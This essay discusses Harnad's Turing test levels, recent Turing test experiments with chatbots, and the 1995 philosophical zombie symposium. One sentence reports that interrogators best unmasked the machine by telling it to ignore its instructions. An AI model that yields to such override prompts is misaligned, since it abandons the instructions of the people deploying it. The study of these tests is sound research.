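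Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit in their experiment, and only one interrogator in 37 mistook the machine for the person. They suggest that short limits may explain the earlier successes. But they tested an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, so the choice of model may also explain the difference. GPT-4o without a persona won only 21 per cent of its five-minute games in Jones and Bergen's experiment.

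Machines are worse at passing as human when they have to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real English speakers to be human 87 per cent of the time and the best machine 38 per cent of the time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) is closer to Harnad's idea of many correspondents, because several people and several AI systems take part.

None of these experiments comes near T2 as Harnad defines it. A pen-pal of forty years has to remember old letters and change its mind while writing to people who know it well. T3 is even further away. The organisers of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest held from 1991 to 2019, reserved the gold medal for a version that required a robot body, and they never awarded it. Temtsin and colleagues know of no current technology that could pass such a test.

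### Learning the signs of feeling from people

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch object that a system trained on human text can reproduce the signs of feeling without having any, because people have written a great deal about pain and love. Consistent with this, Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to spot the machine. They suggest that the training text makes such answers easy to imitate. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or told the model to ignore its instructions.

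T3 partly meets the objection. A robot that had only learned to copy phrases such as "ouch" would soon fail the test, because it would also have to protect an injured hand, learn from the accident and plan around it for years.

But a robot could also learn these things from people, by training on recordings of how they move and what they do when they are hurt. T3 specifies what a candidate can do, not how it came to do it. Harnad thinks a candidate's origin has no bearing on whether it has a mind. He may be right, but the origin can still affect what an observer should conclude. Nobody suspects that a crab guarding a wound is copying people. If a robot trained on people guards a wound, its training may explain the behaviour whether or not it feels anything.

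Harnad would probably reply that "only a fool argues with the indistinguishable", and that people also learn from one another how to talk about pain. But each person knows that they themselves felt pain before learning the word for it, and nobody knows of a robot that did. A robot that began to describe its own feelings without ever having encountered human talk of them would be harder to explain away. In his 1994 essay, Moody argued that zombies could pick up such talk from us but could never have invented it.

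## The zombie debate in the Journal of Consciousness Studies

Moody claims that zombies could never have invented talk of feeling, and thinks that a society of zombies would lack some of our concepts and philosophical problems. This contradicts Harnad's paper in the same issue, which assumes that nothing observable would be different if we were all zombies.

The journal published a symposium on Moody's essay in volume 2, number 4. Its editorial introduction, *Zombie earth* (1995), lists twelve commentators and a response by Moody. Moody in his original essay, and Flanagan and Polger, Dennett, and the computer scientist John McCarthy in their contributions, argued about Harnad's assumption without citing his paper.

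### Moody's zombie planet

Moody argues against conscious inessentialism, Flanagan's name for the view that anything a mind does consciously could in principle be done without consciousness. Moody gives two reasons why people believe it. The first is that experiments can show that consciousness regularly accompanies some brain state, but not that it must. The second is that psychologists increasingly find that the main processing involved in recognising people, solving problems and using language happens outside consciousness.

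He then imagines a planet whose people behave much as we do but experience nothing. Their mathematics and natural science would look like ours, but some of their words would mean something different. When we say that someone understands Chinese, we mean partly that there is something it is like for that person to understand it. The zombies could mean only that the person gives the right answers.

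Dreaming is one of Moody's main examples. Zombies might wake up with apparent memories that don't fit the rest of what they believe, and they might call this dreaming. Human philosophers disagree about whether people experience dreams while asleep or, as Dennett had suggested, only seem to remember them on waking. The zombies would easily understand Dennett's suggestion, but they would have no idea what it meant to experience a dream.

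Moody's other main example is the inverted spectrum, the puzzle of whether one person might experience red as another experiences blue although both use the same colour words. He thinks the puzzle depends on an idea of "internal seeing" that zombies would lack. He illustrates this with the *Terminator* films, in which the audience sometimes sees through the robot's eyes, with readouts of distance and speed at the bottom of the screen. We understand these shots because we can imagine looking at the readouts while also looking at the world. Moody thinks zombies could not understand them.

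If some of these zombies visited Earth, we would become suspicious if we tried to explain the inverted spectrum to them and failed, not merely because they had never thought of it. We would have to try early, before they picked up our way of talking.

If Moody is right, Harnad is wrong that we can never know whether something is a zombie, at least for creatures that developed on their own. But Moody's argument would also support Harnad's hope that the full set of human abilities rules out zombies, because one of those abilities is inventing the concept of consciousness.

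However, Moody allows that there may be no discoverable physical difference between zombies and us that would explain why only we are conscious. If there is no physical difference of any kind between the two planets, the same physical processes run on both, yet people talk about the inverted spectrum on only one. Something non-physical must then be affecting what people say, which Harnad calls telekinesis. Moody may not mind this, since he is agnostic about whether materialism is true.

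### Could zombies invent the words?

Flanagan and Polger reply that conscious inessentialism is the view that each intelligent activity could go on without consciousness, not a view about whether anyone could detect a zombie. It could be true even if zombies in fact talked differently from us.

They also tell stories about how zombies might come to use our words. Zombies notice that other zombies sometimes bump into trees, so they start shouting "Watch out!", and they call having one's light receptors pointed the right way "seeing". While they recharge at night, their speech centres sometimes stay active. In the morning they report what these produced, such as a story about Jane in a tree, and call the reports "dreams". They could then ask, as human philosophers do, whether dreams happen during sleep or only on waking.

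Flanagan and Polger construct a zombie version of the inverted spectrum. Light from grass normally puts a zombie in a state that makes it say "green". In an unusual zombie, the same light produces the state that makes other zombies say "red", but a second crossed wire makes it say "green" anyway. Because the unusual zombie talks normally, the others can wonder which of them are wired this way.

These stories explain how the words might arise, but the last one doesn't reproduce the human puzzle. An engineer could find the crossed wires by opening up the zombie, but people who worry about the inverted spectrum think that even a complete examination of someone's brain might not show how red looks to them.

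Flanagan and Polger concede that words about consciousness are very unlikely to arise among Moody's zombies, and insist only that it is possible. This concession matters for Harnad because if zombies almost never start talking about consciousness by themselves, and conscious creatures often do, then a society of robots that started doing so would provide strong evidence that they were conscious. The evidence would fall short of proof, as the evidence for quarks does in physics.

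Flanagan and Polger think the hardest question is why consciousness evolved when unconscious creatures might have managed as well. They consider several answers. One is that consciousness lets animals learn about their particular surroundings, but they object that computers learn without it. Harnad also asks, in his argument from natural selection, why unconscious creatures would not have done as well. But Flanagan and Polger suspect that consciousness does help human beings learn, even if other creatures could learn without it, and they expect biologists and psychologists to help work out how. Harnad thinks any such role for feeling would be telekinesis.

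### Dennett's zimboes

In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) argued that both sides had failed to imagine zombies properly. If zombies behave exactly as we do, they say everything we say about dreams and colours. If conscious people were likely to develop this vocabulary, zombies were just as likely to. So Dennett thinks Flanagan and Polger are wrong to call it improbable that zombies would develop it.

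This follows if the zombies behave exactly as we do, but Moody had said only that the people on his planet behave in "very similar" ways. McCarthy (1995), in *Todd Moody's Zombies*, complained that Moody was inconsistent, because his zombies behave like humans at the start of the essay but are later puzzled by human talk about consciousness. McCarthy asked whether a real Moody zombie wouldn't behave as though it understood consciousness as well as Moody does.

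Dennett uses the word "zimbo" for a zombie that can keep track of its own states and reflect on what it finds. He argues that only a zimbo could pass a demanding Turing test, because the judge can ask what it was like to answer the last question, and then what it is like to think about that.

Dennett uses pain to show how much a zimbo would have. In a simple animal, a damage sensor triggers an escape, but in people other plans can override the signal, and the resulting conflict leaves memories, complaints and desires for revenge. Dennett thinks these effects, and the further effects they have, are all there is to a pain's hurting. A zimbo would have all of them, and would also think it was conscious and wonder why its pains had to hurt. He concludes that once someone has explained all this, there is no further consciousness to add or take away.

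Dennett supports this with a parody he calls "health inessentialism". Suppose someone says that people need to be healthy to swim the English Channel, but an unhealthy creature could in principle do everything a Channel swimmer does. The purpose of health then seems mysterious, but only to someone who thinks of health as an extra part that could be removed while everything else in the body kept working. He thinks people make the same mistake about consciousness.

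The comparison shows that people can seem to imagine removing something when they can't coherently do so, but it doesn't show that consciousness is like health. A doctor who knows that every part of a patient's body is working properly has no further question about the patient's health. Someone who knew everything about how a zimbo worked could still, it seems, wonder whether it felt pain. Physicalists can think so too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of them accept that a creature that only behaved or functioned like us might lack experience.

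Dennett may still be right that many people imagine zombies badly. *Zombie Intuitions* proposes that one reason is a bias in how people draw inferences from words with several related senses. On this hypothesis, people who find philosophical zombies conceivable are partly responding to the word "zombie". This would be a problem for arguments that start from what people can conceive, but Harnad says his argument does not start there.

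### Harnad's replies to Dennett

Harnad agrees with Dennett that no behaviour would distinguish a zombie from a person, but he thinks there would still be a fact about whether a given being felt anything. In his commentary on Dennett's later draft, Harnad discusses Dennett's method of heterophenomenology. Researchers collect what people say about their experiences, along with their blushes, heart rates and brain activity, to work out what people believe about their own minds. They don't assume that these beliefs are true.

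Critics had objected that Dennett's method leaves out the experiences themselves. Harnad is willing to let Dennett include them in the data. He also grants that feelings might match brain functions perfectly, so that a scientist could predict every feeling down to the smallest noticeable difference. But, as in his reply to Humphrey, he thinks such predictions would not explain why anything hurts.

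Dennett's draft divides philosophers into an A team, who think an account of functions leaves nothing out, and a B team led by Chalmers, who think it leaves out consciousness. Harnad says he belongs to neither. He finds a molecule-for-molecule copy of himself without feelings about as likely as a copy of the moon without gravity, and he doesn't believe in functionally equivalent zombies made of other materials either. But nobody can explain why a copy of Harnad would have feelings in the way that physicists can explain why a copy of the moon would have gravity.

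In *Logical Possibility of Zombies*, Harnad said that debating whether zombies are possible was of no interest and that it was better to face the lack of any explanation of why we are not zombies. In a letter to the *Times Literary Supplement*, Harnad (2006) allowed that Dennett might be right that imagination can't solve the problem, but insisted that Dennett was wrong to think there was no problem.

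Harnad mostly avoids the charge of imagining zombies badly, since he doesn't claim that they are possible. But when he asks why attention to an injury has to be *felt*, he still invites readers to take away the feeling and keep everything else. If Dennett is right, they can't do this, any more than they can take away a swimmer's health and leave the body working perfectly.

Dennett and Harnad also disagree about whether zombies have beliefs. Dennett says that Chalmers's zombie twin believes he is conscious just as fervently as Chalmers does. Harnad answers that a zombie can't do anything fervently. People could interpret its internal states as meaning "I am conscious", just as they can interpret a sentence in a book, but Harnad holds that real belief, like real aboutness, requires feeling.

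One difficulty is that people have many beliefs they aren't thinking about. Harnad discussed this in the 2006 letter, using the example of his knowledge that a mouse is no bigger than a breadbox. He isn't usually thinking about this, but when he does, it feels like something. He says the capacity for such moments distinguishes him from a zombie with the same stored knowledge. Dennett could reply that the zombie's stored knowledge guides its behaviour in the same way, and that this is enough for a belief.

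### Other ideas for detecting a zombie

McCarthy, approaching consciousness as a designer of robots, argued that a successful robot would have to keep a record of its past beliefs and actions, observe its own goals and intentions, and be able to explain why it believes something. He thought these abilities would amount to a substantial part of human consciousness and would have all the observable qualities of the real thing, even if someone called them "pseudo-consciousness". Harnad could accept all this and still ask whether the robot felt anything.

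McCarthy also thought that robots could work well with few or no human emotions. If so, a useful robot need not act as though it feels pain, but Harnad's T3 robot must, because people do.

Güzeldere (1995), in *Varieties of zombiehood*, distinguished three kinds of zombie and argued that Moody's argument was invalid. Flanagan and Polger thought it was valid but had false premises. Selmer Bringsjord defended what he called "impenetrable" zombies.

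The philosopher Mary Midgley wrote on zombies and the Turing test for the symposium. In a later article, *Zombies Can't Concentrate*, she rejected the idea that consciousness could be removed like an appendix without affecting behaviour. She argued that effort shapes much of what we do, that effort requires attention, and that attention can't be unconscious. If she is right, a creature that could concentrate as people do would have to be conscious, and its behaviour would show this. Harnad would ask why the same selection of information couldn't happen without feeling. Midgley's claim that attention must be conscious needs support from more than just creatures already known to be conscious.

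In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, the computer scientist Lanier joked that zombies differ from people only in their philosophy, so only zombies who are philosophers can be detected, and that Dennett is obviously a zombie. The joke points to a weakness in identifying zombies by what they say about consciousness, because some people sincerely deny that there is anything to explain beyond function, and nobody seriously concludes that they feel nothing.

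### If feeling does nothing, why do people talk about it?

The physicist Avshalom Elitzur also took part in the symposium. His later *Consciousness Makes a Difference* raises the most serious problem for Harnad. People say they are baffled by consciousness, and saying so is a physical event that must have a cause. Physicalists hold that consciousness and brain processes are the same thing, so they have to attribute the bafflement to an error, which it should be possible to identify and eventually find in the brain. Elitzur argues that no such error could produce the bafflement people actually express, so consciousness itself must cause it. He dislikes this conclusion because it would violate the conservation of energy, and he calls himself a reluctant dualist.

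One can accept the question without accepting Elitzur's answer. The finished theory that Harnad describes would explain everything people do, including his writing *Why and How We Are Not Zombies*. It would therefore explain, without reference to his consciousness, why he wrote that each of us can "observe" our own consciousness, so a zombie Harnad would have written the same four-page paper.

People normally trust an observation because the thing observed helped to produce it. A thermometer reading is evidence about a room because the room's warmth moved the mercury. If feeling has no effect on what people say, their reports of feeling seem to be no evidence that they feel. The same problem arises for what people silently tell themselves, if the brain produces that too. Lloyd, in *Twilight of the Zombies*, concludes that if zombie language can be consistently interpreted, no test could show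 whether anyone is a zombie, including oneself.

Harnad's writings contain two replies. The first is that people can't be wrong about what they are feeling while they feel it. Someone with a toothache doesn't infer the pain from hearing themselves complain. A zombie that said "I have a toothache" would be saying something false, but in Harnad's view it would have no beliefs, so it could not be mistaken about itself.

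This is a good reply about present pain, but it doesn't explain why what people say about their pain is true. It also covers only a very short time, since Harnad accepts that people can misremember and misdescribe their feelings. Anyone writing a paper about a toothache relies on memory, and if the ache had no effects, it did not help form that memory.

Harnad's other reply would be that feelings and functions go together perfectly, so people who sincerely report pain do have it. A report could then be evidence of pain even if the pain didn't cause it. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm because low pressure causes both, and one brain process might similarly produce both the pain and the report. But people trust barometers because they have seen storms follow. To check that pain goes with reports of it, they would have to rely on their own memories of pain, and the objection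 calls those memories into question.

The objection disappears if the ache *is* the brain process, because then the ache causes the complaint. Harnad had accepted that the two are in some sense the same thing, but six years later, in the 2006 letter, he still maintained that feelings could have causal power only if mind moved matter. He can't consistently hold both views if "the same thing" means strict identity.

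In his commentary on Dennett, Harnad asks for an explanation of feeling that avoids both telekinesis and epiphenomenalism, the view that feeling is a by-product with no effects. He doesn't offer one because he thinks no one can.
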